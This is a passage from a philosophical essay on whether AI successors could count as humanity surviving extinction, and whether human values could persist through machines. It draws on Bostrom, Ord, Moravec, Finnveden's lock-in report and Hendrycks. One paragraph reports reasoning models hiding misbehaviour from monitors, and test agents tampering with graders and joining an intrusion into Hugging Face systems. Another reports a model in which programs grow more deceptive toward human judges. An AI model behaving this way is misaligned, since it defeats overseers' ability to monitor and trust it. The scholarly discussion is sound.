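|---|---|---|---|
| Living *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Bostrom: intelligent life from Earth | Survives | Survives | Returns |
| Ord: humans and moral agents we give rise to | Extinct | Survives | Extinct |
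| Greaves and MacAskill: humans and descendants of comparable moral status | Probably extinct | Survives, if its status matches ours | Extinct |

None of these philosophers has to call the AI's victory a good outcome. Bostrom most wants to prevent what he calls "existential risks", which include extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential for desirable development. A galaxy of paperclips would fall into the second category, so he can call it an existential catastrophe while denying that it is an extinction.

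The wider definitions matter more when people count future lives. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that a civilization spread across the Milky Way could have 10^36 future lives without digital minds and 10^45 with them. In the second case, digital people would outnumber biological ones by about a billion to one. Someone could quote the larger number as a reason to prevent human extinction, though hardly any of the "humans" in it would belong to our species. Torres warns that agreement on preventing extinction may be superficial, because someone who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and someone working to replace it can both sincerely say they oppose human extinction.

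### Humans without humanity

The plain definition excludes the AI, but Finneron-Burns argues that it is too permissive about human survivors. She describes catastrophes that leave members of *Homo sapiens* alive and yet seem to end humanity. One, which she calls Last Man Standing, is the case of the couple who can't rebuild the population. She doesn't say how many survivors would be enough. She compares this to asking how many grains of sand make a heap, and takes the lack of a clear answer as a sign that humanity isn't a matter of numbers.

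In the Stupid Virus scenario, an infection spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. Billions might survive, but nobody could follow an argument or compose a song. Anyone who thinks extinction is bad because it would end science and art should find this just as bad. In the Hell on Earth scenario, people can still reason, but they all live wretched lives, perhaps after a climate disaster or under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would not consider humanity to have survived there either.

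She also discusses a case of Frick's in which people live in separate generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge that an earlier one existed. Frick thinks the species survives here but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. These people could be clever and happy, but they would have no connection to earlier or later generations, so nobody could continue what a grandparent had left unfinished.

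All four cases show that people want more than the survival of the species, but they are weaker evidence that humanity would be extinct. Suppose the virus wore off after two generations and children began to talk again, or the world government fell. On Finneron-Burns's view, humanity would have gone extinct and then come back, even though the same families had been there all along. It seems more natural to think that humanity survived in a terrible state. She distinguishes the idea that flourishing is part of what humanity is from the idea that it gives humanity its value. The second idea explains why survival in Hell on Earth would be so little comfort, without implying that billions of living people are extinct.

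The cases do point to another definition, on which humanity consists of what humans can do and enjoy. Frick's list of our special capacities includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, music, science and a sense of history. If humanity consists of these capacities and the achievements and flourishing that come from them, it could continue without humans. Finneron-Burns imagines that people have uploaded their minds to robots, or that AI has become conscious by itself. The machines make discoveries, have emotions and never catch a disease. They feel no physical pain because they have no nerves, and they may have to work so little that they have plenty of time for "robot games and leisure".

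Bostrom and Ord can accept that humanity survives in this world. Finneron-Burns replies that, if so, they never cared about humans themselves, only about things humans happen to do. She defends a narrower definition of humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if machines replaced us, however accomplished they were, and she thinks this would be no better than human extinction that left nothing behind.

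To explain why the bodies should matter, Finneron-Burns borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it makes no difference whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but we may care that our own kind writes them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli finds this unconvincing because Finneron-Burns hasn't shown that kinship should matter to us enough to guide a rational choice between policies.

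Sauchelli's objection has some force. People have also appealed to kinship to justify favouring their own race, so anyone who uses it to favour humans needs to explain why species is a better place to draw the line. But his standard may be too strict. A father who wants his daughter to inherit the farm doesn't usually have to prove that she will run it better than a stranger. Kinship can give people a reason to want human successors even if it gives an impartial observer no reason to prefer them. Whether that is enough depends on whether extinction is supposed to be bad for us or bad for the world.

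### Organisms or minds

The philosopher Sauchelli starts from what we are rather than what we value. According to animalism, we are biological organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*. On one version of this view, a person exists only while the organism is alive. On another, a corpse is still one of us, so some of us would still exist for a time after human extinction.

The psychological approach holds that we are minds or selves, which our bodies normally keep going. The usual argument for it involves a brain transplant. If a surgeon moved a woman's brain into another body, and her memories and character went with it, many people would say that she had moved into the new body. It also seems possible for machines to keep a body alive after the mind has gone for good. If a person's mind and body can each continue without the other, they can't be the same thing.

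If animalism is true, no AI made of silicon could be one of us. If the psychological approach is true, it depends on what a mind needs:

- Some theories hold that consciousness requires living tissue of a certain kind. An AI could then be one of us only if it was conscious and had the right biological parts, which an AI in an ordinary data centre doesn't have.
- Functionalism holds that mental states depend on what they do and not on what they are made of. An AI with the right ones, such as consciousness and a continuing set of memories, plans and character traits, could then be one of us, and Sauchelli suggests that we might see it as an exceptionally gifted relative.

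If functionalism is true, some of us would survive a plague that killed every member of *Homo sapiens* but spared such machines. Sauchelli doubts that today's AI systems qualify, because he isn't convinced that a digital system can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are. The psychological approach also implies an unfamiliar extinction risk. If each of us lasts only as long as our memories connect, an event that erased everyone's memories would end us all, even if every body stayed alive.

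Sauchelli thinks writers on AI risk need a definition of "us" that includes our evolved descendants but excludes dangerous AI. He tentatively proposes a property, H, that belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organism properly related to it. The relation could involve ancestry, and perhaps also the ability to appreciate and develop our culture. A later species that read our novels and improved our technology would have H, but a machine would not, because it isn't a biological organism.

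Gradual replacement is a problem for H. Suppose the environment decays so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with machinery, until only the nervous system is biological. Later they might grow new bodies. An animalist who defines us by H has to say that the original organisms are gone and that we went extinct, although everyone still remembers their own childhood. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree. They would do better to adopt the psychological approach, but on many versions of it we could lose H and still exist, for instance by uploading ourselves, so H would no longer determine who counts as "us".

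It isn't clear that anyone needs the definition Sauchelli asks for. If a cult of fifty thousand people released a plague to which only its members were immune, and then repopulated the Earth, humanity would survive. The cult would still be about as dangerous as anything could be, and people could condemn its members and try to stop them without denying that they were human. Similarly, even if an AI that killed everyone counted as human, its victims would have had every reason to switch it off.

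A theory of what we are also leaves out the connection to us that a successor seems to need to count as "us". If people are minds, then a conscious alien with memories and plans is the same sort of thing as a person. Yet if humans died out tomorrow, nobody would say that humanity had survived because such an alien, with no connection to us, was alive on the far side of the galaxy.

### Descent, resemblance and continuity

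The roboticist Hans Moravec thought machines would have such a connection because they would be our children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a world in which the human race had been usurped by its "own artificial progeny", and compared the machines of his day to newborns that still needed a parent's care. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, he also claimed that robots will be "a continuation of us", and will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them.

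In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer asked how beings without a trace of biology could be descended from us. Moravec answered that human minds would deliberately shape the robots, and that our thoughts represent us better than the chemistry of our cells does. He compared the switch from DNA to another medium to the switch from vinyl records to CDs, because "it is the tune that matters, not the platter". He said the first robots would start with our values, skills and dreams.

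If humanity's survival depends on what each generation passes to the next, descent isn't enough, because what is passed on can change. Moravec expected it to change. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of Moravec, describes his forecast that robot-run companies will move some of their work into space. When one of these companies fails, its robots will be left unsupervised, and will compete and evolve into what Moravec calls "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The wildlife would descend from us just as the first robots did. But that wouldn't be enough to count as humanity surviving, just as an ancient species of fish hasn't escaped extinction because humans descend from it.

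In *Species Identity*, Morton (2018) imagines that our descendants torture children as an art form and consider us too primitive and deluded to be their kin. If they had a rival species, unrelated to us, that supported what we care about most, Morton thinks we should help that species. He adapts this from Parfit's work on personal identity, which suggests that we should care less about whether a future person is literally the same person as us than about whether we are connected to them in the right ways. For species, Morton thinks this connection is mutual. We think of future people as "us" because we expect them to see the world much as we do and to think of us in the same way.

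Morton may be right about which side to help, but that doesn't settle which side is humanity. Humans have tortured children before without ceasing to be human. Resemblance without any link to us also seems too weak to count as humanity surviving. Otherwise, humanity could survive the death of everyone on Earth as long as people just like us happened to live on a distant planet, even if neither planet ever sent the other a message.

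Psychological continuity, in which a later mind carries on an earlier one's memories and intentions, is too strict a requirement for humanity's survival. In 130 years almost everyone now alive will be dead, and their memories will not have continued in anyone else's mind. Humanity can survive that, as it has many times before. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlives all of its trees as long as new ones keep growing. Humans pass on language, stories and know-how to the young as well as a biological inheritance, but in Frick's disconnected generations the cultural inheritance has stopped.

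An uploaded mind has the strongest claim to continuity. Platt reports that Moravec, while still in high school, imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. In a later version, a robot surgeon removes a patient's brain slice by slice, simulating each slice as it goes, until the skull is empty and the patient, who has stayed conscious throughout, is running on a machine. It is hard to identify a slice at which the patient died. An animalist will answer that the patient was the organism, which died on the table, and that the machine holds a copy. A scanner that left the brain intact would strengthen this reply, because two minds would then remember the same childhood and at most one of them could be the patient.

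This dispute matters less for the survival of humanity. A billion uploads who kept their memories and customs would carry on nearly everything that one generation normally gets from another, whether or not each of them was the original person. But for humanity to survive this way, the uploads would have to be conscious, and there would have to be enough of them. If Sauchelli's doubts about digital consciousness are right, they would be detailed records of people who had died. A single upload would be in the same position as the couple in Last Man Standing, or a worse one.

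A trained language model fits Moravec's idea of a mind child better than the robots he was building, which were learning to cross a room. Humans make it, and it learns from an enormous quantity of text that people wrote. But no particular person's life continues in it, and nobody knows whether it feels anything. Inheriting a great deal of culture isn't enough, because a national library does that too, and humanity wouldn't survive in a library with no people left. The model has a better claim than the library because it can use what it inherits, for example to discuss *Hamlet* or help someone write a eulogy. Whether it is part of humanity or only a very capable archive depends largely on whether it is conscious and whether it would continue human projects after people were gone.

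An evolved descendant species could have the best claim to count as humanity surviving. Sauchelli imagines descendants whom biologists would rightly classify as a new species but who speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and have minds much like ours. He quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says that evolution into a distinct species wouldn't in itself be cause for concern. The plain definition, applied strictly, would count this as extinction, which seems a good reason not to apply it that way over a million years. The change may come much sooner. Morton expects genetic engineering to produce, within a couple of centuries at most, creatures as different from us as we are from the Australopithecines, our small-brained relatives of a few million years ago.

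Survival therefore seems to depend on both descent and resemblance. An evolved species that keeps our languages has both, while the space wildlife has only descent and the people of the distant planet have only resemblance. Over a long enough time, however, even a good line of descendants would stop resembling us. Mogensen describes a view on which this needn't matter, provided that they become alien "for the right reasons". Someone who cares about the values that govern the future could count later beings as human if each change that led to them, especially each change in values, could be ratified. Morton similarly describes beings who have thought things through more deeply than we can, and whose values developed from ours.

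This rules out the murderous AI, regardless of what it is made of, because its victims never agreed to what it did. It would also rule out the cult, even though its fifty thousand people are alive and human. A test with that result measures whether good agents control the future rather than whether humanity survives.

### Whether the word matters

Many people who care about the future don't need to know whether a non-human successor would count as humanity surviving. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible only needs to know how many minds the future will contain and how happy they will be. If there are a billion happy uploads, whether they count as human makes no moral difference to that person. The question also doesn't matter to someone who cares only that science continues.

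Mogensen thinks the definition of humanity should follow from what we value. People who want to conserve valuable things that already exist will naturally choose a definition based on mental and physical similarity to people today, which excludes radically alien descendants. He adds that hard cases are less likely in the nearer future, when the extinction of *Homo sapiens* and the extinction of humanity will probably coincide. AI could be an exception, because it might produce a successor with a serious claim to be one of us long before evolution could.

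Anyone who values humanity itself will find it harder to set aside the question of what counts as humanity. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we should sustain humanity because it has final value. He can't decide what is valuable first and then treat the definition of humanity as a matter of taste, because whether uploads have the value he wants to sustain depends on whether they are part of humanity. The same goes for Finneron-Burns, who wants our own kind to carry on.

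Everyone else still faces a practical problem, because no definition of catastrophe matches both the loss of humanity and the loss of value in every case. *Are existential risks just about humanity* considers defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the potential for value in the universe. Under that definition, the loss of humanity and all its descendants would not be an existential catastrophe if aliens would do as well with our part of the universe as we would. The post therefore keeps Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's own long-term potential, and accepts that an "existential catastrophe" might in theory not be bad at all.

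## Whether human values could be carried on without humans

Human values could survive even if nothing that counted as human did, because a machine could keep pursuing human aims. Those values could also disappear while our descendants flourished, as might happen among Moravec's space wildlife. A successor that starts with our values would still have to keep them through an enormous number of copies, repairs and redesigns.

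### Aims, methods and records

A successor could inherit particular aims, such as ending disease, keeping elections fair or writing good music. It could inherit the ways humans revise their aims, for instance by listening to arguments or noticing that a principle has a bad consequence. Or it could inherit only records of what humans valued, in books, films and court judgments.

An aim is gone when no agent would pursue it for its own sake, even if it easily could. Machines that repaired one another only to keep a factory running would not be carrying on the aims of medicine. Human ways of revising aims are gone when no agent would change its mind for the kinds of reasons that changed human minds. In 1750 many Europeans accepted slavery, and over the next century argument, testimony and revolt turned most Europeans against it. A machine that held the values of 1750 and ignored all argument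 would have kept those people's aims but not their ability to improve them. Records are gone when nobody could work out from what remains what humans cared about. This could happen even if every disc survived, if nobody could decode them.

| Successor | Human aims | Human ways of revising aims | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that enforce one constitution for ever and allow no amendments | Some survive | Gone | Survive |
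| Machines that argue about ethics as people did and now disagree with us | Some gone | Survive | Probably survive |
| The paperclip maker, with a copy of every library | Gone | Gone | Survive |
| Crows that learn to smelt copper | Gone, unless they happen to share some | Gone, unless they evolve something similar | Whatever they dig up |

Records are the easiest of these to keep, but they can carry on human values only if a reader cares about what is in them. Renaissance scholars took up ideas from Roman books that hardly anyone had opened for centuries, and a later species could do the same with ours.

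### Storing values for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI would let an institution preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Lock-in is a state in which some set of values or institutions controls the future and is very unlikely ever to change. The report argues only that lock-in would be feasible, and leaves open whether anyone would choose it. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and an institution that wants to keep its values and has unchallenged economic and military power. Humans would presumably found the institution, but they wouldn't have to stay alive, since machines could do all its work.

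The institution first needs a detailed statement of its values, and writing is a poor way to provide one. Nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about embryo screening, because they didn't write down enough of their views. The institution could store a whole mind instead. It might scan and emulate a human brain, or build an AI that talks to the founders about borderline cases until it can predict what they would say about new ones.

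It then has to keep that mind from decaying. Computers occasionally flip a bit, and over a million years these errors would add up. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at the next comparison. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million, because at least two copies have to fail together. With five, it is wrong about once in 100 million. Machines can protect calculations the same way, by running each part several times and passing on the most common answer. The repetition needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much per step as one of a million.

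These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the institution would also keep copies on several continents and replace any it lost.

A stored mind is no use unless other machines act on its judgments. The institution therefore needs AI that shares its goals and would harm it only by accident. Nobody yet knows how to build such AI reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. Human-level AI would be good enough, and it wouldn't have to outcompete less trustworthy systems, because a dominant institution could ban those. The institution could also study each design for as long as it liked.

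Loyal machines might not stay loyal, because they have to learn about the world and learning may change what they want. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, it could come to care about different things without any copying error. The institution's main protection would be its stored minds. When a hard question came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original judge, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. Suppose the founders wanted democracy to last, and ten thousand years later a thousand digital citizens merge into one and still claim a thousand votes. The copy would never have met such a being, but its values wouldn't have drifted over that time. To guard against a slanted briefing, the institution could brief many copies in different ways and have them debate the answer. It could also periodically reset its ordinary workers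 to a tested state, though this might be a serious wrong if they were conscious. If drift were still a concern, it could ban the philosophy or technology that raised hard questions.

The remaining threat is disruption from outside. Ord puts the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Most of the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes comes from dust that would block sunlight for years and kill crops. Machines with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could keep running until the dust cleared, and biological plagues would not affect them. In a billion years or so, they would have to move to other solar systems. An institution with far more loyal machines than there were other agents could watch all of its potential rivals. Human extinction would make this easier, because there would be no people left to rebel. Finnveden and colleagues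 note that an institution could in principle replace the entire population with loyal machines for this reason, though they think stability would not require anything so extreme. The main exception is an alien civilization, which might be stronger than the institution when the two first met.

Past attempts at permanent rule have a poor record, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years. But regimes have usually fallen to foreign armies, coups by their own supporters, the deaths of their leaders, or new technologies that changed what people wanted. A world government staffed by loyal machines that never aged would avoid most of these threats.

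However, the safeguards would have to be extraordinarily good. If there were a 1% chance per century of a permanent change in values, the chance of getting through a million years without one would be about 2 in 10^44. For an even chance, the institution would have to cut the risk to about 7 in 100,000 per century. Ord's figure for the natural risk to humans is higher than that, so the argument works only if the machines are much harder to wipe out than people.

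Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing values and resisting disruption. They are less sure about building loyal AI and preventing drift, because they can't show that they have ruled out every way values might change. They think stability for millions of years on Earth is especially feasible, since a civilization could achieve it by stagnating completely. They think even a trillion years of stability is more likely than not to be feasible if no aliens interfere.

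### A mistake in the first copy

Error correction preserves any mistakes in what the institution first stored, so if the original AI misunderstood what humans care about, every later copy would misunderstand it in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that roughly the right values might be good enough. Founders might prefer to pass on their values imperfectly to an AI once, rather than have every generation of parents pass them on imperfectly to their children.

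Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that an AI with roughly the right values could still be disastrous. He claims that human value is fragile, meaning that it has many components and losing just one could make the whole future worthless. Suppose an AI learned everything about human values except that people get bored. It might work out the best experience a mind can have and then make every mind repeat it for billions of years. If it missed our wish for contact with reality, it might give everyone the thrill of discovery without any real discoveries. Yudkowsky doesn't think every omission would be this bad. He puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of things we must not lose, and says we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these.

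The argument relies on the AI being very powerful and pushing its goal to an extreme, so that it would give up any amount of what the goal leaves out for slightly more of what the goal includes. It also relies on a view about how the components of value combine. Suppose a future scores 100 for happiness and 0 for variety. If its value is the sum of the scores, it has lost one good thing and kept another, but if its value is their product, it is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples persuade people who think that at least a few components multiply. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, would find nothing wrong with the endlessly repeated experience.

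Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objects that leaving out boredom would be a strange sort of small mistake. A system that learns from photographs what human faces look like will get many details slightly wrong, but it won't leave out noses. Likewise, an AI that learned our values from a vast amount of human writing probably wouldn't miss a whole component. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the typical faces such a system produces are a misleading guide. An AI that pursues its goal as hard as it can looks for whatever scores highest, and the image that a face detector rates as most facelike may not look like a face. Both sides could be right, because an AI might learn our values well enough to describe them and still go wrong when it pushed them to an extreme. In that case, a successor that accepted a good outcome would be much safer than one that pursued only the best.

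Another reply is that boredom would arise without anyone designing it in. An agent that keeps doing the same thing will fail at most goals, so any successor able to do science or build spaceships would have to value trying something new. But this would give it variety only in its methods. A gold-mining machine, for example, might keep experimenting with drills but never pursue anything except gold.

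If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, differences in values between humans could be dangerous too. A devout farmer and a secular artist might each find the other's perfect universe empty. Someone who expects both universes to be good has a reason to doubt that value is so fragile, while anyone who expects both to be bad should worry about extreme optimisation by humans as well as machines.

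*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current AI models have only acquired preferences, not inherent values, even though they can discuss boredom, mercy and fairness at length. Natural selection shaped animals to survive and reproduce, whereas users' demands shaped AI. A model can act on a human value when the context calls for it, but it lacks the bodily systems that keep an animal's values active all the time. If this is right, a current model left alone after human extinction would have no lasting motive to continue our projects. But the argument is theoretical, and engineers might make a machine's aims persist without giving it a body.

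Recent AI behaviour gives a more direct reason to worry about the first copy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models when their written reasoning showed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The paper also describes a 2026 test of AI capabilities at OpenAI with roughly 1,200 agents, which spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case measures all of a model's values, since both involve models under pressure from a penalty or a grade. But founders who relied on tests like these could store a mind that had only learned to pass them.

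### Competition among successors

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would erode human values even if developers gave some AIs good ones. Natural selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already meet these conditions, because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

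Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to be selfish, in the sense that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to do better over time. Other companies then copy it or lose business. Hendrycks adds that several generations of AIs could pass within a few minutes.

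The Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads, shows what would have to happen for a human aim to survive this. Let z be how strongly a machine holds the aim, and let f be its fitness, the number of copies it leaves. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(f / average f, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring.

The first term, a covariance, is negative when machines that hold the aim leave fewer copies than the others. The second term, an average over all the offspring, is negative when offspring hold the aim less strongly than their parents did.

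Suppose half the machines spend some of their energy on keeping human concert halls in repair. The other half do not, and so leave 1% more copies. Every offspring has exactly its parent's aims, so the second term is zero. The share of machines that maintain the halls falls from 50% to 49.75% in one generation. After 1,000 generations, or about six weeks if a generation takes an hour, the machines that don't maintain the halls outnumber those that do by about 21,000 to one.

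Perfect copying therefore isn't enough to preserve an aim. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would also make the first term zero, because it would allow no rivals with different aims. They also mention the possibility that very capable machines would all be equally good at gathering resources, whatever their final aims. A machine whose aim was to build concert halls would then build factories first and the halls later. This might protect human aims for a long time, but a machine that eventually spent resources on halls would still fall behind one that never did.

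How humanity died out could decide whether the machines left behind competed with each other. A plague that killed everyone in 2036 might leave machines that had worked for hundreds of companies and armies, with nobody to settle disputes between them. If a single institution had already taken control of the world, its values could last, whether they were good or bad.

Biological evolution works mostly through small random changes, but AI systems may redesign themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. A program may have little in common with the one it designs, so the second term of the Price equation, which measures change between parent and offspring, could be large. Without further assumptions, the programs need not even become fitter over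 time. But if fitness has a limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies, the population comes to consist of programs with the highest fitness that any of them can reach. If deceiving human judges also helps a program get more computing power, the programs become both more capable and more deceptive. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests would be safer than using human judgment.

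In the model, humans control which programs spread, and human extinction would end that control. Farmers can breed sheep that never shed their wool only because people shear them. Without humans, computing power would go to whichever machines could get it.

Lo and Zhao model how competition among AIs might benefit humans while humans still exist. Each AI can either use some of its resources to help humans or put them all into copying itself. Helping humanity in general gives an AI no advantage, because its rivals share the benefits. But AIs built on the same technology can all fail at once, and humans may choose to restart the ones that helped them, so helping can improve an AI's chance of surviving such a failure. This incentive breaks down if humans are too bad at telling helpful AIs from selfish ones, or if AIs become good enough at repairing themselves. Human extinction would remove it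 by ending the restarts. Lo and Zhao also find that good behaviour established through human control can fade once the control ends.

Their result concerns help for living people, which would be impossible after an extinction, but the reasoning applies equally to any human aim that uses resources without bringing any back. Curiosity would probably survive competition because it leads to better technology, and honesty between trading partners might survive too. Music, mercy towards the weak and respect for the dead look much more vulnerable.

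### Successors that change their minds

Successors might also give up a human aim because they had thought about it and decided we were wrong. Our way of revising aims would have survived, even though that aim had not. Some people would be content with this, since they expect future humans to change their minds too.

It is hard to design an institution that allows this kind of change but prevents drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several signs that a machine's values have drifted. One is that an earlier, less informed version of the machine, given an accurate summary of the later version's views, is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Many Europeans of 1750 would have said that about their great-grandchildren's views on slavery, religion or the education of women, so this test can't distinguish corruption from moral progress. Another sign is that the machine reaches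 different conclusions when it is given the same arguments in a different order. This seems a better test because it checks for a fault in the reasoning instead of a disagreement with the past.

An institution could instead allow change only in a few approved ways, such as voting or moral reflection. After human extinction, though, the voters would have to be machines or emulated people, so the founders would still have to get the first copy right. Societies that reflected for long enough might also all end up with similar values, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, if so, an institution could lock in whatever values it liked only if it refused to do some kinds of philosophy. Keeping a particular set of human aims for ever might require no longer questioning them, and it is far from obvious that present aims deserve that protection.

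### Artificial heirs as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose that people should prepare successors in case humanity can't be saved. They imagine a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that gives people time to act. Humanity would build humanoid robots to carry on its knowledge and the best of its character.

Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to learn to imitate her sick daughter well enough to take the girl's place. Some of the proposed robots would succeed particular people in this way. Each would receive a large store of the person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, along with character traits drawn from the person's history. Others would start from average human psychology instead of a particular person's. Lavazza and Vilaça have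 since clarified that they mean training an AI to behave in these ways, not uploading minds.

Somebody would have to decide which traits to pass on. The robots would presumably be rational, averse to harming others and fond of the things that humans enjoy. But a society of only kind, submissive robots like Klara might not work very well, since a good society sometimes needs tough people. There would also be too few robots for everyone to have one, so somebody would have to decide whether to exclude criminals and whether to favor the young, artists with rich inner lives, or old people who have been through a great deal.

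Lavazza and Vilaça would give these choices to what they call the "ultimate algorithm", a machine-learning system built by leading experts and supervised by the whole world. They admit that a vote would respect people's freedom better, but they think the question is nearly impossible to settle by majority decision, especially in a hurry, and nobody could correct a mistake after humanity had died out. People could still vote on whether to use the algorithm. It would have to be able to explain its choices, treat groups fairly and handle situations not covered in its training.

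But the algorithm wouldn't remove the disagreement. Its designers would train it to favour traits such as helpfulness and non-violence, and so would already have decided much of the question it was meant to settle. A warrior culture and a pacifist sect would object to different training data, just as they would have voted differently.

Choosing the right traits would also not guarantee that the robots kept them. Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge that scarce energy could make the robots compete and become aggressive. Like any machines without people, the robots would also have to learn to make their own spare parts before the old supplies ran out.

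Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that the proposal accepts extinction too readily. The money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing it, including by making AI safer. A rogue superintelligence might also stop the plan by taking the computing power the successors needed. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of successors, if ready in time, might be able to fight back. Erler answers that friendly machines strong enough to protect the successors from a rogue AI should be able to protect us too. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that a superintelligence that replaced us might itself be a tolerable heir. Erler finds this unlikely. The usual fear is of a powerful tool that pursues a goal perversely, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster, and such a tool would have few of the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want to pass on.

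Erler concedes that it could be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* that they want to prevent extinction too, and that people can work on prevention and successors at the same time. They would turn to successors only if prevention failed. They also suggest that the successors could be partly biological, with lab-grown brain tissue connected to computers, which might make consciousness more likely.

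Preventing extinction and building robot successors are compatible projects, but they compete for money. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a certain sum could reduce it to 9%. Spending the sum on prevention would gain 1% of the value of humanity's future. Suppose the same sum spent on successors would have a 50% chance of working, and their future would be worth 30% as much as ours. The gain would be 10% × 50% × 30%, or 1.5%, so successors would be the better investment. If the successors were unconscious and their future were worth only 5% as much as ours, the gain would fall to 0.25%, and prevention would be four times better.

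## Whether a world can have value with nobody left to experience it

If nothing can be good unless somebody experiences it, robots that carried on our projects without feeling anything would do little to make up for our extinction. Philosophers debated whether value requires experience long before anyone proposed such robots, mostly using scenery as their example. World 1, which has no agents, is the simplest case if we also assume that nothing in it feels anything. It would still have forests and, for a while, paintings in museums, but it isn't obvious that these would make it better than a world of bare rock.

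### Beauty that nobody sees

Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing is good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness. He said nobody would think it rational to make nature beautiful where no one could ever contemplate it, even though a painter may work without thinking about who will look at the picture, and a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who ends up knowing it.

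In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asks readers to imagine two worlds that no human has ever seen or ever could. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth without one redeeming feature. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should produce it rather than the ugly one if nothing better were possible.

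Moore needed only one counterexample to refute Sidgwick. If the beautiful world is even slightly better than the ugly one, then some value doesn't depend on anyone's experience. He accepted that any real choice would affect conscious beings, whose good should come first, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people there to enjoy it.

One reply is that readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and picturing them brings in an observer's point of view. A sunset exists only from a particular place on the ground, and from far enough away it is just the edge of a shadow. The filth in the ugly world is whatever most disgusts us, but a dung beetle might like it. We would probably prefer the beautiful world even if unseen beauty had no value, because we would rather look at it. Our preference is therefore weak evidence for Moore's conclusion, though this doesn't show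 that he was wrong.

Moore himself retreated from this view in *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, where he says that unseen beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of beauty. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, traces how his position changed after that. By 1912 Moore thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience.

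Even Moore's original view gives little comfort about human extinction. If there is beauty on planets nobody has visited, nearly all the beauty in the universe is already unseen, and it would remain if we died out. But we would lose the appreciation of beauty, which Moore considered worth far more than beauty alone.

### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described the last man to survive the collapse of the world system, who kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley used the case to argue against a principle he found throughout Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The principle permits the killing because no other people are left to harm. Routley thought the killing was plainly wrong and concluded that the principle was false.

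Lamb points out that this shows less than later writers have often assumed. Routley's 1973 paper doesn't mention final value. He even suggested, without much enthusiasm, a repair that doesn't need it, which was to forbid acts that would harm other people if there were any around. He only later argued, writing with Val Routley, that the last man acts wrongly because he destroys things of value.

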